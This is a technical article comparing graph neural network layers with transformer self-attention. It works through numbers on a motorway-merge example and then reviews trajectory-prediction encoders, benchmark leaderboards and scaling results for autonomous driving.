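*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives a general form for a graph layer, which covers at least eight earlier models:

$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i' = U(h_i, m_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$ before the layer and $h_i'$ is its vector afterwards. $N(i)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to $i$, and $e_{ij}$ holds the features of the edge between $i$ and its neighbour $j$, such as spacing or closing speed. The message function $M$ computes what $j$ contributes to $i$, $m_i$ is the sum of these contributions, and the update function $U$ combines that sum with the node's own vector. Training adjusts $M$ and $U$. Every node uses the same two functions, so the layer works for any number of vehicles. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) also allows an average or a maximum in place of the sum.

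In the simplest version, each message is the neighbour's number and the layer takes the average. A self-loop, an edge from a node to itself, adds the node's own number to that average. In the first layer, A averages its own 0 with C's −4 and the zeros of B and the ego vehicle, which gives −1. The ego vehicle averages three zeros and stays at 0. In the second layer, the ego vehicle averages its own 0, A's −1 and B's 0, which gives −1/3.

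The ego vehicle's number is 0 after one layer because C is two edges away and its number doesn't enter the first update. Training can't change that. The −1/3 results from aggregation, which divided C's signal by four at A and by three at the ego vehicle, leaving a twelfth of it. A later part of the network could learn to multiply by twelve, but the right factor depends on the traffic. If A had one more neighbour, the ego vehicle's number would be −4/15.

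If each layer sums instead of averaging, A has −4 after one layer and the ego vehicle has −4 after two, which equals C's real acceleration. The values match only because there is a single two-step route from C to the ego vehicle. A fifth vehicle with edges to both would double the result to −8, and a third layer on the original graph gives −16. A sum also doesn't separate how many neighbours are braking from how hard they brake. Twenty neighbours slowing at 0.2 m/s² produce the same −4 as one truck braking at 4 m/s². An average is the same for two braking neighbours as for twenty if they all brake equally hard.

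### Weights from the graph and weights from the scene

The graph convolution is a compromise between summing and averaging. For one node, it is

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W h_j\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including its self-loop, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the merge, A has four edges, the ego vehicle and B have three each, and C has two. The weight from C to A is therefore $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, and the weight from A to the ego vehicle is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. With $W$ set to 1 and $\sigma$ left out, the ego vehicle has 0 after one layer and −0.41 after two.

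These layers work well when the edges are informative. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports 81.5% accuracy in classifying the nodes of Cora, a citation network, against 55.1% for a neural network that ignores the edges. But the weights depend only on how many edges each node has, as *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A braking truck and a parked car with the same number of edges get the same weight.

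A graph attention layer computes the weights from the vectors instead. It gives each edge a score and turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i, W h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{r \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ir})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the learned vector $a$ reduces the result to one number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. $N(i)$ includes $i$ itself. *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) calls this masked attention, because the layer computes scores only for pairs with an edge.

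Suppose A's score for C is 2 and its other scores are 0. C's weight is then $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 0.71, so A's number becomes −2.84 after one layer. If the ego vehicle's score for A is then 2 and its scores for itself and B are 0, A's weight is 0.79 and the ego vehicle's number is −2.24 after two layers. Much more of C's signal reaches the ego vehicle than with averaging, but it still takes two layers.

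This scoring formula makes every receiver rank the same neighbours in the same order, which is a flaw in traffic. The product with $a$ splits into one part that depends only on the receiver $i$ and another that depends only on the sender $j$. The receiver's part is the same for all its neighbours, and LeakyReLU doesn't change the order of the scores, so only the sender's part affects the ranking. If a braking truck ranks first for the car behind it, it also ranks first for a neighbouring car that is about to leave by an exit. A later version, GATv2, combines the two vectors before applying LeakyReLU, which lets the ranking differ between receivers.

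### Self-attention

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of elements. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. It then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key measures how relevant $j$ is to $i$, and $z_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Each query and key has $d$ entries. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, so *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) divides by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the scores in a range where training works well.

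That paper introduced the transformer, a network made of such layers. Each layer applies several sets of the three matrices, called heads, in parallel and joins their outputs. It then adds the result to the original vector, rescales the sum to a standard size and passes it through a small feed-forward network.

Suppose the ego vehicle's scores, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 2 for C and 0 for itself, A and B. With one head and $W_V$ set to 1, C's weight is 0.71 and the ego vehicle's number is −2.84 after a single layer.

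Acceleration alone couldn't produce those scores. The ego vehicle's acceleration is 0, so its query would also be 0 unless the network added a constant. With a query of 0, all four scores would be equal and the layer would output −1, the plain average over every vehicle. A real network's vectors also include position, speed and lane, so it can learn to give a high score to a braking vehicle ahead in the target lane.

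| Layer | Ego vehicle after one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over neighbours | 0 | −0.33 |
| Graph convolution | 0 | −0.41 |
| Graph attention | 0 | −2.24 |
| Summing over neighbours | 0 | −4 |
| Self-attention | −2.84 | −2.84 |

The last row assumes that all four vehicles give C a score of 2 in the first layer. Each then has the value −2.84, so a second weighted average changes nothing.

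### Crowded scenes

If we add 20 vehicles that don't affect the merge, such as cars on the opposite carriageway, each with an acceleration of 0 and a score of 0, C's weight under self-attention falls from 0.71 to $e^2/(e^2+23)$, or 0.24. The ego vehicle's number shrinks from −2.84 to −0.97, although C is braking as hard as before. A plain average over all 24 vehicles would give −0.17, so attention still preserves more of C's braking. The leader-and-follower graph gives the same results as before because the new vehicles have no edges to the original four.

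Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that some dilution is unavoidable. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds $\delta$, a standard softmax cannot give any of $n$ elements a weight above $e^\delta / n$. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put almost all its weight on the right item at the training sizes, but the weights spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

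How soon this becomes a problem depends on the gap. In Gemma 2B, a language model, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens. With that gap, an element with the top score would have a weight of 0.93 among 24 elements and 0.31 among 673 if all the others had the bottom score. If a driving network had similar scores, adding 20 cars would do little harm, but adding several hundred map elements might.

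*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a relevant element keeps a fixed share of the weight only if its score rises with the logarithm of the number of elements, $n$. In the merge, C would need a score of 4.04 to keep its weight of 0.71 among 24 vehicles. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests one remedy on language models, multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$. If that factor is 1 for four vehicles, it is 2.29 for 24, which raises C's score to 4.58 and its weight to 0.81. Other remedies replace softmax with a function that gives low scores a weight of exactly zero, or remove elements before the softmax, much as a sparse graph does.

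Dilution isn't always harmful. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that ignored elements may only shrink the output, which a later normalization step can undo. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) uses this to sharpen diluted attention. Normalization would help here if the 20 extra cars contributed only zeros and the vectors held several numbers, since normalizing a single number leaves only its sign. But irrelevant cars in real traffic also speed up and slow down, which adds noise that rescaling can't remove.

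Graph layers don't automatically remain accurate on larger inputs either. In *Attending to Graph Transformers*, Müller, Galkin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to count triangles in small graphs. On larger graphs, the accuracy of their best transformer fell from 99% to 55%, and that of GIN, a standard graph network, from 72% to 34%.

### Self-attention as message passing on a complete graph

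The general form of a graph layer also describes self-attention. Joshi shows this by matching the parts:

1. The message from $j$ to $i$ is $\alpha_{ij} W_V h_j$. In the merge, C's message to the ego vehicle is 0.71 times −4, and the other messages are 0.
2. The layer adds the messages: $m_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V h_j$. For the ego vehicle, the total is −2.84.
3. The update function $U$ adds $m_i$ to $h_i$, normalizes the result and applies the feed-forward network. These are the remaining steps of a transformer layer.
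4. The sum includes every element, so $N(i)$ is the whole scene. The graph is therefore complete, with a self-loop at every node.

If the sums in the softmax and in step 2 include only elements with an edge to $i$, the same formulas describe graph attention with dot-product scores. The original graph attention layer has the same structure but, as Müller and colleagues note, scores pairs differently.

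The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the scores of all elements, but the message function $M$ may use only $i$, $j$ and their edge. Each message therefore carries two quantities, $\exp(s_{ij})\,v_j$ and $\exp(s_{ij})$, where $s_{ij}$ is now the dot-product score. The layer sums each quantity separately, and $U$ divides the first sum by the second. For the ego vehicle, the sums are −29.56 and 10.39, which again gives −2.84. *X-LogSMask* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the correspondence as a theorem about the standard transformer layer.

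Self-attention and graph layers are the same kind of operation. If a transformer predicts traffic better than a graph network, the reason must therefore be something more specific, such as which pairs of road users the model passes information between, how it scores those pairs, what information it is given about each pair, or how it was trained.

Despite the equivalence, a transformer also doesn't automatically have information about the graph's connections. Müller and colleagues tested whether networks could detect if two nodes of a molecule's graph were connected, a task where guessing gives 50%. A transformer with no information about the graph scored 56%, and GIN scored 98%. Adding encodings of the graph to the node vectors raised the transformer's score to 97–98%. In traffic, positions and headings already give much of the geometry, but they don't show whether two nearby lanes connect.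 A transformer can use those connections only if they are included in its input.

### Fixed neighbours or learned ones

Self-attention has to learn from data which vehicles matter, while a prescribed graph specifies part of this in advance. The clearest evidence that even a sensible graph can hinder learning comes from robot control. *My Body Is a Cage* (Kurin et al., 2020) studied policies that control simulated robots with different numbers of limbs. Existing methods treated limbs as nodes and joints as edges, on the assumption that the body's shape would help the network learn. One of them, SMP, performed just as well when the true body graph was replaced with a star, in which every limb connects to one centre. It performed worse with the limbs in a line, perhaps because messages had further to travel. Another, NerveNet, performed about equally well with all the graphs, although it learned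 more slowly at first with a complete graph.

They then built a transformer that ignored the body graph, and it clearly outperformed SMP. They attribute this to the difficulty of training networks to pass information through several nodes in a row. The transformer also combined messages differently from SMP, so the star experiment better isolates the effect of the graph. Each result comes from three training runs.

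The robot study's finding may not carry over to driving, because a robot's joints stay the same while it moves, whereas the edges in a traffic graph change from second to second. The study also didn't test well-chosen traffic edges. In the motorway experiment by Diehl and colleagues, a complete graph did worse than a sparser one, which suggests the opposite of the robot finding, but the experiment didn't include transformers.

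Graph layers and self-attention also differ in how they handle edge features. In a graph layer, the closing speed between A and C can go straight into the message function and change the whole message. Plain self-attention has only one vector per vehicle, so the network must compute any fact about a pair by comparing two vectors. Designers can add a number for each pair to its attention score, but this changes only how much weight C gets. The pair's features must also go into the values to change the content that reaches the ego vehicle. Müller and colleagues listed the best way to give edge features to transformers as an open question.

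### Depth, over-smoothing and over-squashing

One layer of self-attention is enough to connect any two vehicles, but more layers can still be needed. In the merge, the ego vehicle's vector has to reflect both that C is braking and that A will soon have to slow down as a result. A's vector can take in C's braking in the first layer, but the ego vehicle's vector can draw on A's updated vector only in the second.

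Adding many layers can cause over-smoothing, in which the nodes' vectors become so similar that the network can't tell them apart. If the merge uses averaging, the four vehicles' numbers all lie between −0.66 and −0.69 after eight layers, and they approach −2/3 with more layers. By then, nothing shows which vehicle is braking. Self-attention can have the same effect in a single layer. If every vehicle gives C a score of 2, all four end up with −2.84. Transformers reduce the problem by adding each vehicle's original vector to the result, which gives C −6.84 and leaves the others at −2.84.

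Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, found that accuracy on Cora fell as they added graph convolutions, from 77.1% with 2 layers to 36.0% with 8 and 31.9% with 16 or more. GCNII, a variant that feeds each node's initial vector back in at every layer, reached 76.3% with both 2 and 64 layers, so it avoided the collapse but gained nothing from the extra layers. Kormann and colleagues conclude that over-smoothing matters little in practice, because most useful information lies close by and distant nodes mainly add noise.

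Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, also argue that over-smoothing is not inevitable. Some architectures never show it, and different measures of it can give conflicting results for the same network. They add that vectors can move closer together and still be easy to separate, so a drop in accuracy may instead come from overfitting or from training signals that fade in deep networks. None of these experiments used traffic. A motorway model that needs only two or three layers to connect the relevant vehicles is unlikely to be as deep as the networks whose accuracy collapsed on Cora, although accuracy there had already fallen from 77.1% to 74.3% by the fourth layer.

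Over-squashing is a different problem, in which a vector of fixed length has to hold information from more and more nodes. If every node has 32 neighbours, three layers bring in information along 32,768 routes, many of which lead back to the same nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica separate two causes that the term usually covers. A computational bottleneck occurs when too many messages go into one vector, which can happen after one layer if a node has many neighbours. A topological bottleneck occurs when the graph has few paths between two regions. In the merge, all information about C has to pass through A to reach the ego vehicle. A direct edge from C would remove that bottleneck but add messages to the ego vehicle's vector.

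Self-attention removes the narrow paths. Müller and colleagues tested this with trees in which information from the leaves had to reach the root. Graph networks couldn't fully fit even the training examples once the trees were four levels deep, while a transformer fitted them at six levels. They note that the task is idealized and that a transformer still has to compress everything into vectors of fixed size. Kormann and colleagues tested three methods that change a graph's edges to relieve over-squashing and found no consistent gain on standard benchmarks.

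### Counting operations and measuring time

Suppose a transformer's input for one scene has 673 elements, called tokens, each representing an agent or a piece of the map. Full self-attention compares 673 × 673 = 452,929 pairs. If each token has 32 neighbours, a graph layer handles 673 × 32 = 21,536 edges, about 21 times fewer.

The saving for the whole layer is much smaller. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the time for self-attention grows as

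$$O(n^2 d + n\, d_{\text{model}}^2)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the tokens' vectors. The first term comes from the pairs. The second comes from multiplying each token by the learned matrices, which costs the same whatever the graph looks like. The feed-forward network adds more work of the second kind. With both lengths set to 128 and a feed-forward network that widens each vector four times, as is typical, one layer needs roughly this many multiplications:

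| Part of the layer | Full attention | 32 neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and weighted sums | 116 million | 5.5 million |
| Query, key, value and output matrices | 44 million | 44 million |
| Feed-forward network | 88 million | 88 million |
| Total | 248 million | 138 million |

The number of pairs falls by a factor of 21, but the total number of multiplications falls by a factor of only 1.8. The saving grows with the number of tokens, and with ten times as many, the sparse layer would need about a ninth as many multiplications as the full one.

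A sparse graph layer needs fewer multiplications than full self-attention but may still take longer to run. Graphics processors run full self-attention by multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, which they do very fast. For a sparse graph layer, they have to look up each node's neighbours, fetch their vectors from different places in memory and add the results to the right rows, so they may spend much of their time moving data. Joshi writes that graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train than transformers on current hardware, except on very sparse graphs or graphs with billions of nodes. This is a general claim, and running times for traffic scenes have to be measured because they depend on the code, the chip and the number of tokens.

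*Attention Is All You Need* describes a similar effect within attention. Scoring pairs with a small network, as graph attention does, takes about as many operations in theory as using dot products, but dot products are much faster in practice because they can use highly optimized matrix multiplication code. Building the graph also takes time. A simple search for the 32 nearest neighbours of every token first computes all 452,929 distances, although each distance takes far less computation than an attention score.

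Full softmax self-attention probably can't be computed in substantially less than quadratic time. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves this under a widely used assumption in complexity theory. A design that scales better therefore has to compute something different, for instance by leaving out pairs or summarizing the tokens.

### Designs between the two

Many designs combine a graph's structure with a transformer's layers. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including adding graph information to the input vectors, changing the attention scores and pairing attention with graph layers.

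Masked attention sets the score of every unwanted pair to minus infinity, so the pair's weight becomes zero. If the software still computes every score before applying the mask, the mask changes the result but saves no computation. Local attention saves computation by scoring each token against only a fixed number of nearby tokens, so the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. With 32 neighbours for each of the 673 tokens, the scores form a regular 673 by 32 table, which suits graphics processors better than neighbour lists of varying length.

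Local attention also limits dilution. If C has a score of 2 and every other token has a score of 0, C gets a weight of 0.19 among 32 tokens but only 0.01 among 673. This helps the ego vehicle only if C is one of its 32 neighbours. Otherwise, information about C has to travel through other tokens over several layers, as in any sparse graph.

A softer option adds a number based on relative encoding to each score:

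$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(r_{ij})$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the relative encoding of the pair and $b$ is a learned function. Suppose $b$ is −3 for the 20 cars on the opposite carriageway and 0 for the original four vehicles. C's weight then rises from 0.24 to 0.65, and the ego vehicle's number goes from −0.97 to −2.60. The 20 cars still have a little influence, so the network can respond if one of them has a high score for another reason, such as crossing the central reservation. The layer still compares every pair, so the extra term doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

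Li and colleagues use the same principle with a graph. They add the logarithm of each pair's connection strength to its score, which almost blocks pairs without a connection. Different heads use paths of different lengths, so one head could cover direct neighbours while another covers nodes two steps away. In the merge, the second head would let C influence the ego vehicle in one layer without a direct edge between them. The method had the best results on 13 of 20 graph benchmarks, none of which were about driving interactions.

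Other designs run a graph layer and full attention side by side. Müller and colleagues compared this combination with each part alone on six small datasets in which neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes. Adding attention to the graph layer improved accuracy on all six, and removing the graph layer usually improved it further. On five much larger datasets, adding attention brought little or no gain. Müller and colleagues suggest that attention over 10,000 or more nodes may bring in too much noise, which is the same crowding problem.

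Latent tokens reduce the number of comparisons by summarizing the scene. They are a small, fixed set of $L$ learned vectors that belong to no particular vehicle. Attention first passes information from all $n$ scene tokens to the latent tokens, then among the latent tokens, and finally back to each scene token. This takes $2nL + L^2$ comparisons. With 32 latent tokens and 673 scene tokens, the total is 44,096, about a tenth of full attention. Doubling the number of scene tokens roughly doubles this total, whereas it quadruples the number of comparisons in full attention. DecisionPerceiver, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, applies this idea to traffic.

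Related methods replace the learned vectors with cluster centres, or with one extra node connected to all the others. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, a graph network with one such node can imitate a transformer. In all of these methods, information between distant vehicles passes through a few shared vectors, which brings back the risk of over-squashing. If the latent tokens don't retain the information that C is braking, the ego vehicle can't get it from them, however relevant it is to the merge.

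## Choosing an encoder for trajectory prediction

Graph layers and self-attention are the same kind of operation, so choosing an encoder for a predictor means deciding which elements exchange information, which coordinates describe them and how much of the weighting the network has to learn. VectorNet, an influential design from 2020, combined a graph with attention, and later encoders mostly changed one or two of these choices.

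### VectorNet

Before VectorNet, most learned predictors drew the map and the traffic as an image and used a grid encoder. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the image with short line segments, called vectors. Each segment covers either 0.1 seconds of an agent's track or a short stretch of a map element, such as a lane boundary or crosswalk. It stores its start and end points, attributes such as a speed limit, and the number of the track or map element it belongs to. If truck C in the merge brakes from 19 to 15 m/s over one second, its track becomes ten segments that shrink from about 1.9 to 1.5 metres.

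The encoder has two stages. In the first, the segments of each track or map element form their own small graph. Each layer passes every segment through a small network, takes the maximum over all the segments and attaches the result to each one. After three layers, a final maximum reduces the track or map element to one vector. This stage works much like a pooled-set encoder. C's vector can encode that its segments are getting shorter.

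In the second stage, every track and map element is a node in a complete graph. Gao and colleagues write its single layer as

$$\text{GNN}(P) = \text{softmax}\big(P_Q P_K^\top\big)\, P_V$$

where $P$ has one row per node, and $P_Q$, $P_K$ and $P_V$ hold the queries, keys and values. This is the self-attention formula without the division by $\sqrt{d}$. VectorNet is therefore a graph network, because it passes messages along the edges of a graph, and also an attention model, because that graph leaves out no pair and the network computes all the weights. The only restriction is in the first stage, where C's segments cannot exchange information directly with A's.

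Applying attention to whole tracks and map elements, rather than to their individual segments, saves a lot of computation. The average scene in Gao and colleagues' private dataset has 795 segments grouped into 76 tracks and map elements, so attention compares 5,776 pairs instead of 632,025.

Gao and colleagues compared VectorNet with convolutional networks that received the same map features rendered as an image. The best image encoder had 246,000 parameters and needed 10.56 billion operations per scene. VectorNet had 72,000 parameters, but it encodes the scene again around each vehicle it predicts, which takes 0.041 billion operations each time. For a typical scene of 30 vehicles, that is 1.23 billion operations, or 12% of the image encoder's total. VectorNet's advantage in computation would disappear at about 258 vehicles.

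On Argoverse, VectorNet's error after three seconds was 3.67 metres, compared with 4.49 metres for the image encoder. On the private dataset, both encoders had an error of 1.00 metre. VectorNet was also trained to reconstruct the vectors of some tracks and map elements that were hidden from it. Without that task, its error was 3.84 metres on Argoverse and 1.05 metres on the private dataset. The new encoder alone therefore accounts for most of the gain on Argoverse, but it did slightly worse than the image encoder on the private data. Gao and colleagues point out that the private data contain many stationary vehicles, which are easy for an image network, whereas Argoverse keeps only the interesting cases.

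In their tests, the other agents contributed little to the average score. Without the extra task, a version given only the target vehicle's own track had an error of 5.24 metres on Argoverse. Adding the map reduced it to 3.94, and then adding the other agents reduced it to 3.84. The gain may be much larger in the few scenes where drivers negotiate, as in the merge. But if all the information about other agents reduces the average error by only 10 centimetres, a better way of encoding interactions can't improve the average score by much.

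### What later encoders changed

LaneGCN (2020) added the connections between lanes. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), LaneGCN's graph convolutions along lanes capture the topology of the map. In LaneGCN, an edge records that the ramp joins the motorway lane, whereas VectorNet treats them as two nodes like any others and has to infer the connection from their coordinates.

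Scene Transformer (2021) applied attention to agents and to time in separate passes. One pass relates the moments of a single track to each other, and another relates all the agents at a single moment. This reduces the number of pairs the model has to process. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo transformer whose decoder, the part that produces the forecasts, instead handles 8 agents at 22 moments in one joint pass. Before masking the pairs that would reveal the future, that makes 30,976 pairs, compared with 5,280 for separate passes. With separate passes, however, one agent's vector can't draw directly on another's braking half a second earlier, so the information has to go through an intermediate step.

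HiVT (2022) splits attention by distance. It first relates each agent to its immediate surroundings, in that agent's own coordinate frame, and then applies attention between the resulting agent summaries across the whole scene. A distant lane can therefore influence the ego vehicle only through an agent near that lane.

Wayformer (2022) simplified the encoder. In its early fusion version, which Baniodeh and colleagues adopted, the same attention layers process the map, the traffic lights and the agents' tracks together as one sequence of tokens. The encoder has no separate layers for how lanes influence cars and how cars influence each other. Wayformer still encodes the scene separately for each agent it predicts, in that agent's coordinate frame.

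QCNet (2023) removed that repetition with relative encoding. One encoding of the tracks and the map serves every agent in the scene, and the software can reuse parts of it at the next time step. QCNet computes attention only between elements within a set distance of each other, so it is as much a graph network as a transformer.

### What leads the leaderboards

Competition results show which complete systems work best. They are weaker evidence about encoders, because the systems also differ in their decoders, their training and whether they use an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several separately trained models.

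The main score on Argoverse 2 is Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to its best forecast. A model that gives all six forecasts equal probability gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gives its best forecast 90% gets 0.01. For joint prediction, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* specifies Soft mAP as the ranking score, which is higher when the model gives the highest probabilities to the forecasts that match the real outcome.

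| Benchmark | Score | Leading published result | Next in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo interaction prediction, 2025 | Soft mAP, higher is better | Parallel ModeSeq, 0.298 | IMPACT, 0.272 |
| Argoverse 2, several agents | Brier-minFDE, lower is better | IMR, 1.59 | QCNeXt, 1.65 |
| Argoverse 2, one agent | Brier-minFDE, lower is better | IMR and LOF, 1.63 | SEPT++, 1.65 |
| Waymo traffic simulation, 2025 rules | Realism, higher is better | AutoWorld, 0.7865 | DecompGAIL, 0.7864 |

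Zhou and colleagues entered Parallel ModeSeq, which uses QCNet's encoder. QCNeXt extends QCNet to joint forecasts. *IMR* (Wang, Pan and Liu, 2026) uses graph attention between elements within a set radius and supplies the distance and direction for each pair. The leaders in prediction therefore tend to combine attention with relative geometry, and at least IMR also limits attention to neighbours, as a graph does.

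Of these standings, only Waymo's may still change. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) reports that the Argoverse 2 leaderboard no longer accepts entries. In that paper's single-agent comparison, DONUT (2025) ranks first with 1.79, followed by a modified DeMo with 1.83, the original DeMo (2024) with 1.84 and QCNet with 1.91.

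Those scores look much worse than IMR's 1.63 mainly because IMR combines ten models. QCNeXt's score with several agents improves from 1.79 as a single model to 1.65 in the comparison that includes ensembles. That difference of 0.14 is more than twice IMR's lead of 0.06. IMR's best forecasts end slightly further from the real positions than QCNeXt's (1.08 metres against 1.02), so its lead comes from assigning better probabilities.

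Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the decoder by keeping QCNet's encoder and changing only what followed it. Their decoder produces the possible futures in sequence, so that each can differ from the ones before it. On Waymo's validation data for single agents, it raised Soft mAP from 0.410 to 0.414, and a new training rule raised it to 0.423. On the test data, an ensemble raised the finished model's score from 0.449 to 0.474, again with the same encoder. The 2025 interaction results also include an entry called "qcnet R braids", with a Soft mAP of 0.192. If it uses QCNet's encoder, as its name suggests, the same encoder appears near both ends of the table.

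The simulation benchmark instead requires 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds of a scene, with the model controlling every road user, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is among the simulated versions, for features such as speed, distance to other agents and leaving the road. If a car collides in 2 of the 32 versions but did not collide in reality, its likelihood score for collisions is roughly 30/32, or 0.94. Collisions count for a quarter of the total score, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

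Many of the strongest simulators resemble language models. SMART turns short movements into tokens and uses a transformer to predict each agent's next token. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) trained SMART further by reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from the realism score. This raised the score from 0.7814 to 0.7857 in the comparison in *AutoWorld* (2026), where the top five systems are within 0.0013 of each other. AutoWorld instead generates movements by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It also learns from laser scans how the surrounding space will fill and empty. Removing the laser-scan component lowered its score from 0.775 to 0.747 in a separate validation test, a far larger difference than any between the top five.

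A model with a higher realism score may not drive more safely in simulation. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves, the best of which scored 0.725.

### Nineteen layers in one model

A fairer test of encoders keeps the rest of the model fixed. Daoud and El-Darieby compared 19 types of graph layer this way on the rounD roundabout recordings. Their model receives one second of history and predicts five seconds ahead. It has two places for graph layers, one for edges between vehicles and one for edges that link a vehicle to itself through time. They started with graph convolutions in both places, then replaced the first, the second or both with each of the other 18 types, for a total of 55 combinations.

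The table gives the ADE over five seconds in metres for some of them.

| Layer type | In both places | Between vehicles only | Through time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution (baseline) | 1.89 | – | – |
| Graph attention | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| GraphSAGE | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| HoGraph | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Transformer | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.70 |
| Molecular fingerprints | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
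| Chebyshev filters | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.66 |
| EGC | 2.62 | 2.46 | 2.22 |

Attention doesn't explain the ranking. Daoud and El-Darieby group EGC with the attention layers, and it performed worst, while HoGraph only adds up the neighbours' vectors and came close to the transformer. HoGraph and GraphSAGE both use a separate weight matrix for the node itself. A plain graph convolution applies the same matrix to a vehicle and its neighbours, so it can't easily treat the vehicle's own motion differently from theirs. The transformer layer had four attention heads, whereas Daoud and El-Darieby list the graph attention layer among the single-head types, so the extra heads may partly explain the gap between 1.58 and 1.26 metres.

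Chebyshev filters give separate weights to information from different distances in the graph. With the filter length in this study, one layer combines a node's own vector with those of its neighbours and the nodes two edges away. In the merge, information about C's braking would therefore reach the ego vehicle in one layer. Graph attention would need two layers, so networks with the same number of layers may not draw on information from the same distance.

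Most of the stronger layers reduced the error more when used between vehicles than when used through time. Transformer layers reduced it from 1.89 to 1.32 metres between vehicles, but only to 1.70 metres through time. The molecular-fingerprint layer, which uses different weights depending on how many neighbours a vehicle has, did better when used only between vehicles than when used both between vehicles and through time.

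The study is small for ranking 55 combinations. All the data come from one recording of 5,400 frames, about 18 minutes of traffic, and a tenth of the data served as the test set. Frames are 0.2 seconds apart, and each predicted trajectory covers five seconds. If Daoud and El-Darieby split the frames at random, almost every test trajectory would overlap with one from training, and a layer that memorizes the roundabout would score well.

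They also report one value for each combination and mention no repeated runs. Each model took about 10 hours to train, so training all 55 with five random seeds each would have taken about 2,750 hours. Without repeats, differences of a few centimetres can't be distinguished from chance, and the best of 55 results is likely to be partly luck. In the experiments by Mészáros and colleagues, differences between random seeds were often as large as those between edge rules. The gap between 1.89 and 1.10 metres is probably too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top few layers is much less certain.

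The model predicts only one trajectory per vehicle and is trained to minimize squared error. If half the drivers leave at the next exit and half continue, the single prediction that minimizes this error lies between the two paths, where no one drives. A layer could therefore score well here but be poor at producing several distinct futures. Every layer also used the same 30-metre graph, so the study tests attention only as a way to weight nearby neighbours, and not over the whole scene, as Wayformer and Waymo's later models use it.

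### Scaling up a plain transformer

Baniodeh and colleagues studied how much a transformer with little built-in structure improves with more data and computation. They trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, nearly 800 times the 574 hours in the public Waymo dataset. Each scene entered the encoder as 673 tokens, and the model predicted up to 11 seconds of motion for eight agents together.

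For each of seven computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes and looked for the one with the lowest loss. With $C$ for training computation, $N$ for the best number of parameters and $D$ for the best number of training examples, they found

$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The scaling exponents behind these figures are uncertain by 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. With the same computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

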